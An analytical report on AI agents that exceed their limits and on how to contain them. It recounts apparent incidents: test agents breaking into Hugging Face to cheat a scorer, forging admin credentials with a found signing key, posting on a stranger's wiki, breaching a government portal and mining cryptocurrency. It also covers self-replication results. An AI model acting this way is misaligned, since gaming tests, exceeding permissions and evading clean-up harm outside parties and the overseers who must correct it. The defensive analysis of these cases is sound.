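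At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on accounts linked to the package store. This alert led OpenAI to its own agents, though nothing yet connected the activity to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created another administrator account. An inventory of what the agents held at the time of the alert would have been badly out of date by the time responders began stopping the runs.

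OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. It had found Hugging Face credentials in the files it saved from the storage account, so it contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account. Willison (2026), a software developer who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk on the incident, called this his favourite detail. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

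Hugging Face had recorded thousands of the agents' actions but could not tell from them which model it was dealing with, and OpenAI, which had the model, did not know where its agents had been. Two credentials and a storage account that the agents held linked the two investigations and answered both questions within a day. This is a practical reason to keep a record of what agents hold, even when the developer is sure which models it is running.

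### What outlasted the clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods (small groups of containers that run together) and dealt with the 311 repositories and 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, the company had reports that all work involving the research model's family had stopped, and it had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the family, which was getting little traffic, and shut it down.

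These figures come from OpenAI alone. The company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see the technical report before it came out, and their agreed period ended on 13 July, so they could not check the clean-up or anything the agents did in the week before the clean-up. The late checkpoint is a reason for caution about the rest, because OpenAI controlled every computer involved and was looking hard for this family of models, yet still missed one for six days.

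After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI took the package store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the erasure as a side effect, since the leaders handling the outage did not know how much the board mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July agents had a new board, and Wijk and colleagues found that over 50 of them were using it within hours.

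The board came back quickly even though the new agents had none of the old messages. The research model had done part of its training while the earlier board was running. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had shared data through improvised channels more and more often as training went on. The rebuild removed the notes but left the weights unchanged, and the weights were enough to produce the same behaviour wherever agents had somewhere to write. Chance probably played a part too, since the agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a smaller one a few hours before.

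The second episode came on 19 July and involved a different model, which OpenAI was running in a separate test. The model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, but its later training was different. Its agents found files that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store, including a signing key that the service used to mark credentials as genuine. The agents could use the key to issue themselves new administrator credentials, and OpenAI points out that they didn't need to keep a program running on the machine they had got into.

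Revoking every credential on a list would not have solved this, because the key could be used to create more. Shutting down the first model would not have solved it either, because the two groups of agents had different weights, ran in different tests, and were connected only by the files the first group had left behind. The forgotten server from March posed a similar problem, but this one was worse because the files gave administrator access to agents that had played no part in collecting them.

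Habits can pass from one group to another in the same way. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing their messages to show who had sent them. At least 19 were doing so by the end of the day. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signing scheme from the old posts.

### One system, 1,200 or two companies' systems joined?

Accounts of the intrusion differ on whether the intruder was one agent or many. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It describes the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent", as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Seen from inside OpenAI, the intruder was about 700 agents, each with its own sandbox and transcript. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*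 (2026) said that the agents had "built an organization", a description somewhere between the two.

The *construction* test gives one developer and two models, and leaves out everything at Hugging Face and Modal. The *permission* test gives 1,200 separate systems, because OpenAI set them up separately, each with a sandbox and a login for installing software. A responder on 20 July could not have used either test to work out where to look.

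By the *control* test, the system was much larger and kept changing. It expanded to include the Modal container on 9 July, added dozens of workers on 11 July, and shrank on 13 July when Hugging Face cut off access. It is hard to say whose control this was. One agent found the user credentials, others used them, and any agent on the board could have done the same, so the holdings belonged to the pool of agents more than to any one of them.

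*Dependence* gives two answers, because every agent needed OpenAI's computers but the attack did not depend on any particular agent. OpenAI could therefore shut down all the agents without Hugging Face's help. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. By early that morning, all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents were still copying Hugging Face's source code the next day. Shutting down only the coordinators would therefore have slowed the attack without stopping it.

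The *shared goals* test gives the strongest case for treating the agents as one system. They had different tasks, but almost all of them were trying to get a cheated answer past the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of that effort. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting access to the scorer, or information about it, as a reason. (OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check that worried them, so the attack gained them nothing.) Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that only others could use. In a group of people, we would take that as good evidence of a common purpose.

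But the agents did not always work well together. Some overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One judged the attack malicious and did not take part. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a dataset, then dropped it when a third agent objected. A single system can contain disagreements like these, as any company does, but they are a reason not to assume that an instruction given to one agent would have reached the rest.

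The attack itself still seems better described as the work of one system. Its members were whichever agents could read the board, and its resources were whatever they had posted there. Treating them as 1,200 separate agents helps in finding out what each one did, but containing them one at a time would have left the board available to the next agent.

The container at Modal was connected to Hugging Face's network, so it is accurate to describe two companies' systems as joined, but that doesn't explain who could stop what. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its servers on 13 July without knowing whose they were, which ended its side of the connection. The agents were still running on OpenAI's computers and turned to OpenAI's own network, where they continued for another six days.

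## What else have agents obtained, spent or left behind?

The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion mostly collected other people's credentials. Other agents have caused trouble by using resources their owners had given them or by writing on a website anyone can edit, so there may be no stolen password to revoke.

The table compares four incidents. Two involve OpenAI's agents, one involves a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and one involves an agent working for a single operator.

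| | What the agents obtained or used | Had anyone permitted it? | Whose machine or card | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 bill, May 2026 | Five large cloud servers, then duplicates of them | Yes, the operator gave full access to the account | Amazon's servers, the operator's card | Volunteers saw the agent; the operator saw the card charge | The operator shut the agent down after about a day |
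| ROME, 2025 | Training hardware, for mining cryptocurrency | Only for training | The developer's training servers | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | The developer traced the activity to the agent and trained against it |
| German wiki, from May 2026 | Space for over 15,000 edits | No, OpenAI meant the agents only to read the web | The wiki's server | The wiki's moderator | It stopped after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI |
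| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Non-public files | No | An Australian government agency's server | OpenAI, almost eight weeks later | Nobody stopped it at the time; the agency secured the portal in September |

### Overspending with permission

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques that connect the internet's large networks. On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 asked the volunteers who run it for help with joining. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) quotes the request, which came from "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's key for Amazon's cloud would expire. The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request.

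According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each for the scan. It then repeatedly reapplied the template that had created them, creating duplicates. A day later the operator found a charge of $6,531.30 on their card, which Amazon eventually reduced to $1,894. People in the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

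The operator had given the agent full access to the cloud account, so by the permission test nothing went wrong, but the permission set no spending limit. The key was due to expire in a few days, but at that rate the agent could still run up a large bill before then. The shop agent's key caps the number of servers, which limits the cost to $480 a day.

Nobody could see the whole problem while it was happening. The volunteers were discussing the agent in their chat channel within minutes of its request, and one worried about what it planned to index, but they couldn't see the bill. The operator could have checked the account, but InfoQ notes that Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours and that its budget alerts rely on the same data.

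The charge on the card doesn't show who did the spending either. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that usually paid $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took its keys and ran AI models on its account, which led to a $14,000 charge in one day. Even in the DN42 case, the agent may not have been the only cause of the bill. Lan Tian's write-up has a heading called "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", and Amazon charges for outgoing traffic, so the volunteers may have added to the bill on purpose.

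DN42 banned the agent and made a rule that only real people can take part. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", but a spending limit would have been a cheaper solution than a better agent.

### Mining on the developer's hardware

ROME is a model that Alibaba trained to carry out long tasks as an agent. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, describes what happened during some of those attempts.

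Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from servers used to train an AI agent. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins. The training team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. When the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, the team compared their times with the training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself, although it hadn't been told to and didn't need to for any of its tasks.

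The agent also opened a remote-access connection from a cloud server to an outside address. This added to its resource footprint, and someone would have had to find and close the connection. The mining is harder to classify because it used processors that the developer had already provided. Lists of the agent's servers and of what it depended on would have looked the same before and after. Only the permission test distinguishes the mining from the permitted use of the same hardware, and the DN42 bill passed that test.

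All the evidence comes from the developer. *Let It Flow* gives no figure for the computing time lost or the coins earned, and does not identify who would have received the coins. It calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of learning to use tools. "Instrumental" normally means useful for reaching a further goal, and it is not clear what goal the coins would have served.

The team responded by building training tasks with hidden security traps, and examples of an agent completing them safely. The training was meant to change the model's behaviour, but it would not have closed a connection that was already open.

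### Messages on a stranger's wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were working on timed tests that involved finding information online, and they exchanged advice on how to cheat. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they had permission to read the web, but OpenAI had not meant them to write to it.

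Counts of what the agents wrote vary depending on what is included. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits by agents on the wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the researchers counted about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, including about 17,000 suspected agent edits. The wiki had been getting two edits a year, and even the lowest count averages about 250 a day over two months.

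The wiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and took them for spam. Business Today (2026) reported that the moderator then deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks, which took tens of hours in all. The agents made backup pages and carried on. The wiki accepts edits from the public, so the agents needed no credential that OpenAI or anyone else could revoke. The moderator could only keep deleting pages or close the site to everyone.

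Deleting the messages did not fully remove them. A group of independent researchers, the Nightingale Collective, found the activity in late August and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. An agent that could read the same history might also have recovered the advice, much as later agents at OpenAI learned from old posts on their board.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The names alone were weak evidence of a link to the company, because anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher". The researchers also found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the episode after Reuters reported it in September, but did not say when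 it had first learned of it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was similar to others it had already shared.

A website moderator had spent six weeks cleaning up after agents without knowing whom to call. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of the agents on 12 more websites within days. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers still finding new ones. OpenAI could stop all of these agents from its own computers, but the pages they had written stayed online until someone found them.

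### Files from a government portal

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released.

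In the Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI's agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created one small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or credentials, or kept a way to get back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported in September that the government had also found no sign of access to personal information, though its investigation was continuing. Three other government systems may have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

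The agent therefore left very little on the portal, and there was no bill to pay or account to close. But developers commonly save transcripts that include what an agent reads, so OpenAI's records probably contain copies of the non-public files it took, which the Australian government can't delete.

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It waited another 29 days before emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, saw the email a day and a half later, 84 days after the breach.

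### Who noticed first

Outsiders noticed first in three of these five incidents, if we include the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face detected the attack on its servers a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. The wiki's moderator started deleting posts in early June, apparently before OpenAI knew about them. The DN42 volunteers saw an agent behaving oddly before its operator saw the charge, though they didn't know about the money.

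The people running the agents did little better in the other two cases. ROME's training team learned of the mining from a firewall that belonged to another part of Alibaba. OpenAI found the Medicare breach before the Australian government did, but only by searching old records. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two further incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" and did not discover or disclose until months later. Ax Sharma, a security researcher, told Coker that if a company with OpenAI's resources can't see what its agent is doing to someone else's system, other organisations should assume they can't either, unless they monitor their agents' actions in real time.

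Three out of five can't be read as the rate at which this happens, because many incidents may go unreported. A developer that catches a problem within the hour may never mention it, so the incidents that become public are probably the ones that lasted longest or upset someone outside the company. There may also be incidents that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's newer disclosures should help a little with underreporting. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a framework that the company promised after the wiki episode. The framework is voluntary and applies only to OpenAI.

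### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a broader collection of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR gathered them for a risk assessment in February and March 2026 and adds new ones as it finds them. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, which are the reports the company publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

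METR scores each case for *overreach*, how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for *deception*, what it did to hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five cases involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. OpenAI evidently had records of the Medicare run, but it still took up to 54 days to find the breach in them.

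The collection doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many agent runs produced the 44 cases. The number of cases is also unreliable. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Almost half of the collection comes from Anthropic, but this may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. A company that published and shared nothing would have no cases in the collection. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

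Some of what an owner would worry about also falls outside the definition. The DN42 agent seems to have believed that it needed five large servers, and it had permission to rent them, so it probably did not "knowingly" exceed anything. The two scores also measure how an agent behaved, not what it held afterwards. An agent that lied about a test result could score higher than one that forgot to turn off a server, though only the second would still be costing its owner money.

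The collection does show that these behaviours occur, in models from more than one developer and often in real use. METR marks the cases that came close to meeting the requirements for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's permission. It judged that keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' demonstrated abilities. That judgement may need revising, because METR began the collection months before the Hugging Face intrusion, during which agents kept returning to OpenAI's own systems after a clean-up.

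METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To calculate how often incidents happen, companies would also have to publish how many runs they checked and how many incidents they found. OpenAI's review of billions of runs could supply both numbers, but so far the public has seen only the incidents the company chose to describe.

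## How far does containment have to reach?

Containment has to cover what an agent can come to affect, which may be far more than its owner gave it. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, a list of what OpenAI had given its agents would have been short and accurate, but it would not have helped contain them.

### Working out an agent's reach

We can work out an agent's reach in rounds:

1. List everything the agent holds now, including tools, credentials, money, machines and scheduled jobs.
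2. Add whatever the agent could obtain or affect by using the things on the list, alone or together.
3. Repeat step 2 with the longer list until a round adds nothing new.

Mathematicians call the final list the *closure* of the first one. If H is the list of what the agent holds, and f(S) is everything the items on a list S can obtain or affect, then R₀ = H and Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ f(Rₙ), where ∪ joins two lists. The agent's reach is the first Rₙ that equals Rₙ₊₁.

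The words "or together" in step 2 matter. If an account requires both a password and a code from the owner's phone, an agent with only the password can't get in, and the account stays off the list. If the service instead emails the code to a mailbox the agent can read, the agent can get in, and the account goes on the list.

For the shop agent, the calculation is short:

| Round | What it adds |
|---|---|
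| Start | The mailbox, cloud key, $2,000 wallet, two sub-agents, nightly job and freelancer's contract |
| 1 | Ten servers; a new instance every night; messages in the shop's name; whatever $2,000 buys, including an account at a second hosting company |
| 2 | A server at the second company, which won't appear on the owner's cloud bill |
| 3 | Nothing new |

Suppose the suppliers want payment before they ship, so the agent can't run up debts by email. If the owner goes away for three days and notices nothing, the agent can charge $1,440 to the card (the cloud key's limit is $480 a day) and empty the $2,000 wallet, which puts $3,440 at risk. On a normal night, it might run one server for an hour and buy $150 of stock, so someone who had only watched it work would guess a much lower figure.

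Suppose the owner gets tired of forwarding renewal notices and makes the agent's mailbox the contact address for the shop's cloud account, its website and its account with a wholesaler, which gives the shop $5,000 of credit. Anyone who can read the contact mailbox can reset the passwords for all three accounts, so they all go on the list. The agent can now order $5,000 of goods from the wholesaler and get the customers' addresses from the website. It can also create new keys in the cloud account without the ten-server limit, so $480 a day is no longer the maximum. At least $8,440 is now at risk over the three days, though the owner hasn't given the agent any more money.

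### When the connections change

The calculation is only as accurate as the owner's knowledge of what each point of access leads to, and that knowledge depends on a record of who granted what. Without that record, people tend to watch what an agent connects to and assume that is all it can reach. Takashita (2026) argues in *Reachability, Not Observation* that this goes wrong when connections are intermittent.

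Takashita, of Waseda University's law school, models a network in two halves that a defender wants to keep apart. Some links between the halves are always on, and the others come on only at the same single step of a repeating cycle. A defender who looks at a random moment will usually see only the permanent links, but has to block both kinds. One simulation had 16,384 points, 2 permanent links, 8,192 occasional links and a 14-step cycle. The defender saw two links at 13 of the 14 steps but needed to block 8,194.

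A defender who watches w consecutive steps of a T-step cycle catches the occasional links with probability w/T, so watching half the cycle works half the time. A defender who knows the timetable needs to block each link only while it is on, which takes a + r/T blocks on average, or 587 here. However, this defence fails every time if the defender's clock is off by one step.

The nightly job fits this model, with no permanent links and one occasional link. If the job runs during one hour of the day, an owner who checks at a random hour has a 1 in 24 chance of seeing it.

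The large gap in the simulation comes from a network designed to rotate. Takashita also measured the real internet, using records of links between the large networks that make it up. Over the two years to September 2026, a defender would have had to block only 1.5 to 1.6 times as many links as were visible in a typical snapshot. For 1997 to 2000, the ratio was at most two. So an ordinary network changes slowly enough for a snapshot to be a fair guide. Agents that schedule their own jobs and load tools on demand may be more like the rotating design, but this is a guess.

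One piece of evidence is an inventory of the tools available to a commercial coding agent. The harness offered 143 tools. The agent could see 43 of them at the start and had to search for the other 100. Takashita sorted the tools' possible effects into ten kinds, such as changing a file or contacting a person, and expected the hidden tools to add some kinds, but the visible tools already covered all ten. This was partly because one of them was a *shell*, which runs whatever commands the agent types.

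The shell also let the agent get around bans on specific tools. For each of ten effects, Takashita removed every tool that listed it, except the shell, and checked whether the agent could still produce the effect. It could still produce five. It could not produce the other five, which included publishing and starting another agent, because they needed a credential that the shell did not have.

A test on ordinary software gave a similar result. Takashita deliberately left eight holes in a trading application whose AI component was not supposed to place orders or change certain records. A search for forbidden names found two of them, while a program that followed every path through the code found all eight.

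The evidence is limited. The inventory covers one session, the coding agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions, and the harness may block some calls that the inventory counts as possible. Takashita also built both the trading application and the program that checked it. The formal result is sound but simple, since each part can be proved with about a line of counting.

### Judging permissions by their effects

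A permission called "send mail" doesn't specify which mail or to whom. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, a survey that also proposes a model, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that we should judge permissions by their effects. They define an effect as an action on some resource, with its recipients and, where it matters, an amount. The shop's owner would then write "may pay these five suppliers, up to $300 a week, for stock" instead of "may use the wallet".

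Under their proposal, each service would publish a signed list of everything a given request could do, which they call an *effect contract*. A checkpoint outside the model would refuse any request that had no contract, or whose contract included anything the owner had not allowed. If a supplier's ordering tool started forwarding customer data, its contract would have to change, even if the tool kept the same name and buttons.

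Wei and Xiong prove that nothing outside the owner's grant can happen if every contract is complete and every effect passes through a checkpoint. The proof is a few lines long, but the two conditions are hard to meet. They acknowledge that contracts for other companies' services would be partly guesswork and that a wrong one would fail silently. They haven't tested a working system, and none of the 55 recent systems they examined covers every part of their model.

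Current practice falls far short of this. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 online servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, a common standard for connecting the two. About 41% offered tools without any login. An agent with internet access can use those tools without a credential, so they should be counted within its reach from the first round.

Effects also help with an old security problem called the *confused deputy*, in which someone tricks a program into using authority that they don't have themselves. Suppose a stranger emails the shop agent a $900 invoice and describes it as overdue. The stranger has no access to the wallet, but the agent does. If the agent pays, anyone who can email it can in effect spend from the wallet.

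One response is to train the model to spot such tricks, but Wei and Xiong don't want to depend on that. In their design, only signed instructions from the owner can grant authority, so nothing in an email or a document can add to it. In their example, an assistant is authorized to send an expense summary to one manager, but a receipt it reads asks it to copy in someone called Bob. The mail checkpoint refuses to send the summary to Bob, however the model interpreted the request. But if the owner had approved both recipients, the receipt could still have caused the assistant to send the summary to Bob. Similarly, a list of five approved suppliers would stop the stranger's invoice but wouldn't stop one of the five from talking the agent into buying 400 candles.

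*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. It is harder to apply to an agent, because the permissions an agent needs depend on a plan it hasn't made yet. For example, an agent writing a report from private records could do the work on the owner's computer or send the records to an outside analysis service. If it picks the outside service, it needs permission to share the records, even though it could have done the task without that permission. Wei and Xiong therefore want the system to compare plans first and choose one that needs less authority.

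They apply the same principle to sub-agents, which should receive only part of the main agent's authority. The shop's mail-sorting sub-agent needs to read messages but doesn't need the cloud key. Without the key, a mail sorter that has been tricked can't start a server unless it can get the main agent to do it.

### Time limits and spending caps

Short-lived credentials limit what an agent can do later. Suppose the nightly job receives a new cloud key at 2 a.m. that can start one server and expires at 3 a.m. A copy of the key left in the notes is useless after that. But the server keeps running after the key expires, as the forgotten one from March showed, so the owner also needs to set the server to shut down automatically.

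With one server instead of ten, three bad days cost at most $144 on the card, and the total at risk falls from $3,440 to $2,144. Most of that is in the wallet. A joint cap of $100 a day on the wallet and the cloud account would cut the total to $300.

A spending cap has to take effect before the money is spent, which Amazon's delayed budget alerts don't do. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that do AI research, checks the remaining budget with a separate authorisation service before each paid operation. Once the budget runs out, the agent can't start anything else that costs money, and any training run in progress stops.

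The agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for a spending cap. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that buy data with a wallet. When sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters. A cap wouldn't have stopped agents from paying twice, but it would have limited the total they spent.

Capping each sub-agent separately doesn't cap the task, since two sub-agents allowed one purchase each can make two in total. Wei and Xiong propose a shared ledger that sets money aside before each purchase and blocks any purchase that would take the total over the limit. The total then stays within the budget however many sub-agents there are, provided the ledger is working and checks the limit and reserves the money in a single step. An agent could still split a job into ten tasks and receive ten budgets, so Wei and Xiong add a rolling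 cap across everything the owner has running.

The number of sub-agents also needs a cap. Takashita treats agents that start other agents like a spreading infection. If each agent makes b attempts to start another, and the harness approves a fraction p of them, each agent has b × p successors on average. The population dies out if that average is at or below one, and may keep growing if it is higher. With eight attempts per agent, the threshold is one approval in eight, so the population may keep growing even if the owner refuses 80% of requests. In the simulations, a cap on the total number of agents contained even a growing population, but refusing most individual requests did not. This assumes that each approval is independent, but a careful owner would probably become stricter after the first dozen.

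### What can agents obtain by themselves?

The function f in the calculation depends on the model's abilities as well as its credentials. A rented server extends an agent's reach only if the agent can get something running on it. Switching to a more capable model can therefore extend an agent's reach even if its accounts and tools stay the same.

RepliBench, a 2025 set of 20 evaluations from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining computing power and money than at copying themselves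 onto new machines and staying there. All the tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

The weaker skills have since improved. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told models to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. These figures exclude refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs.

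These targets were easy, each with one known type of weakness and no defences. The Claude and GPT models copied another model's weights because they have no access to their own. But Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model whose weights anyone can download, copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it went from one machine to three more in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy ran independently, so revoking the first agent's credentials would not have stopped the others.

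In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic reported in October that small AI models may soon be able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. One small model got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of this size can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Larger models, from GLM-5.2 upwards, managed the whole process in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match them by the end of 2026 if past trends continue. The copies might take days to double in number, but no cloud company could cut them all off.

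These experiments measure what models can do when asked, but there is also some evidence of agents obtaining resources without being told to. The podcaster Robert Wiblin describes a METR test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular AI model through an account it had been given. The account had run out of credit, so Claude found a free model elsewhere and used that. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports another test, in which an OpenAI agent took cryptocurrency to pay a transaction fee.

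Both agents lacked something they needed to finish a task, which complicates the case for spending caps. A cap limits what an agent can spend from its owner's accounts, but it may also give the agent a reason to look for resources elsewhere. Caps therefore need to be combined with limits on where the agent can look.

An agent that obtains a resource may not be able to keep it, which is why METR had doubts about rogue deployments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small ones. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

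### Does reach take in half the internet?

An agent with a browser and a mailbox could in principle affect anyone who has a website or reads email. If containment has to cover all those people and sites, the boundary seems to take in much of the internet, and an agent would have to be unable to do anything to count as safe.

The worry about usefulness has some support. Six of the ten effects in Takashita's inventory leave something behind after the agent's working memory is wiped: changing a code repository, changing an outside service, publishing, sending a message, scheduling a job and starting another agent. The agent also does its useful work through these six, so blocking them all would leave it very little to do. The true number may be higher, because Takashita counts plain internet access as leaving nothing behind, yet OpenAI's agents, which were only supposed to read the web, left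 thousands of messages on a German wiki.

But counting something as within an agent's reach doesn't mean forbidding it. The calculation shows where a check would help most, and often a few links account for most of the reach. In the shop's case, moving the contact address for three accounts back to the owner's private mailbox puts those accounts, the $5,000 of credit and the unlimited servers out of the agent's reach. The owner has to forward renewal notices again, but the agent can still buy candles.

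The size of the set also depends on what counts as "could obtain". It makes sense to separate what the agent can obtain on its own from what it could obtain only if a person agreed or a security flaw existed. For the shop agent, most of the internet is in the second group, which an owner can shrink by letting the agent visit only its suppliers' websites.

This separation is less reassuring for agents that are good at finding flaws. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a security test in which agents were given internet access and, in a few runs, used it to act against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest security tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. For agents like these, either the boundary has to include a large part of the internet or the agents have to be disconnected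 from it.

Asking a person to approve every step an ordinary agent takes would be safe in theory, but people who see too many requests stop reading them. Wei and Xiong suggest sorting effects by whether anyone can undo them. An agent could read, draft and make reversible changes under standing permission, but would need new approval for anything irreversible, such as a payment or the release of private data. The shop agent could then fill a basket overnight and leave it for the owner to pay for in the morning.

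An owner who wants the order paid for overnight has to decide whether the extra sleep is worth the risk. Even with the joint cap of $100 a day, a problem that goes unnoticed for three days can cost $300.

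## Can an agent's resources be tracked?

To work out an agent's reach, somebody has to keep a list of what it holds. The information is scattered. The mail company knows about the shop agent's mailbox and the cloud company knows about its servers, but neither knows that the same agent uses both. The agent's own notes are the closest thing to a full list, but somebody deleted the entry for the server from March while tidying them.

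Researchers and companies have proposed improving records by numbering each running instance, signing each permission, logging each action or labeling each machine.

### Numbering the instances

An aircraft's tail number leads an investigator to its incident and maintenance history. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar IDs for instances of AI systems. Each ID would have an identifier, a string of characters that no other instance shares, and attributes, which can be anything worth knowing about the instance. The company that runs the instance would assign the ID. The paper suggests starting with three attributes: the system's published documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one created or that created it.

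The links between IDs matter most when an agent uses sub-agents. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a fraudster's agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, and each makes scam calls through a telephone service. The service stores the sub-agent's ID with the record of each call, so police can follow the links from a call back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues accept that police might still identify the first agent and its user by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

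Ordinary credentials don't show which actions and sub-agents belong to the same agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an OAuth token is specific to one service. It can't connect an agent's actions at two services, or connect a sub-agent to the agent that started it.

A business that receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the company it names issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can guard against alteration and forgery. But an attacker's agent could still present a copy of someone else's genuine ID, so the ID also has to be bound to what the instance sends. A version of this problem occurred by accident on the message board OpenAI's agents used, when one agent posted under another's name.

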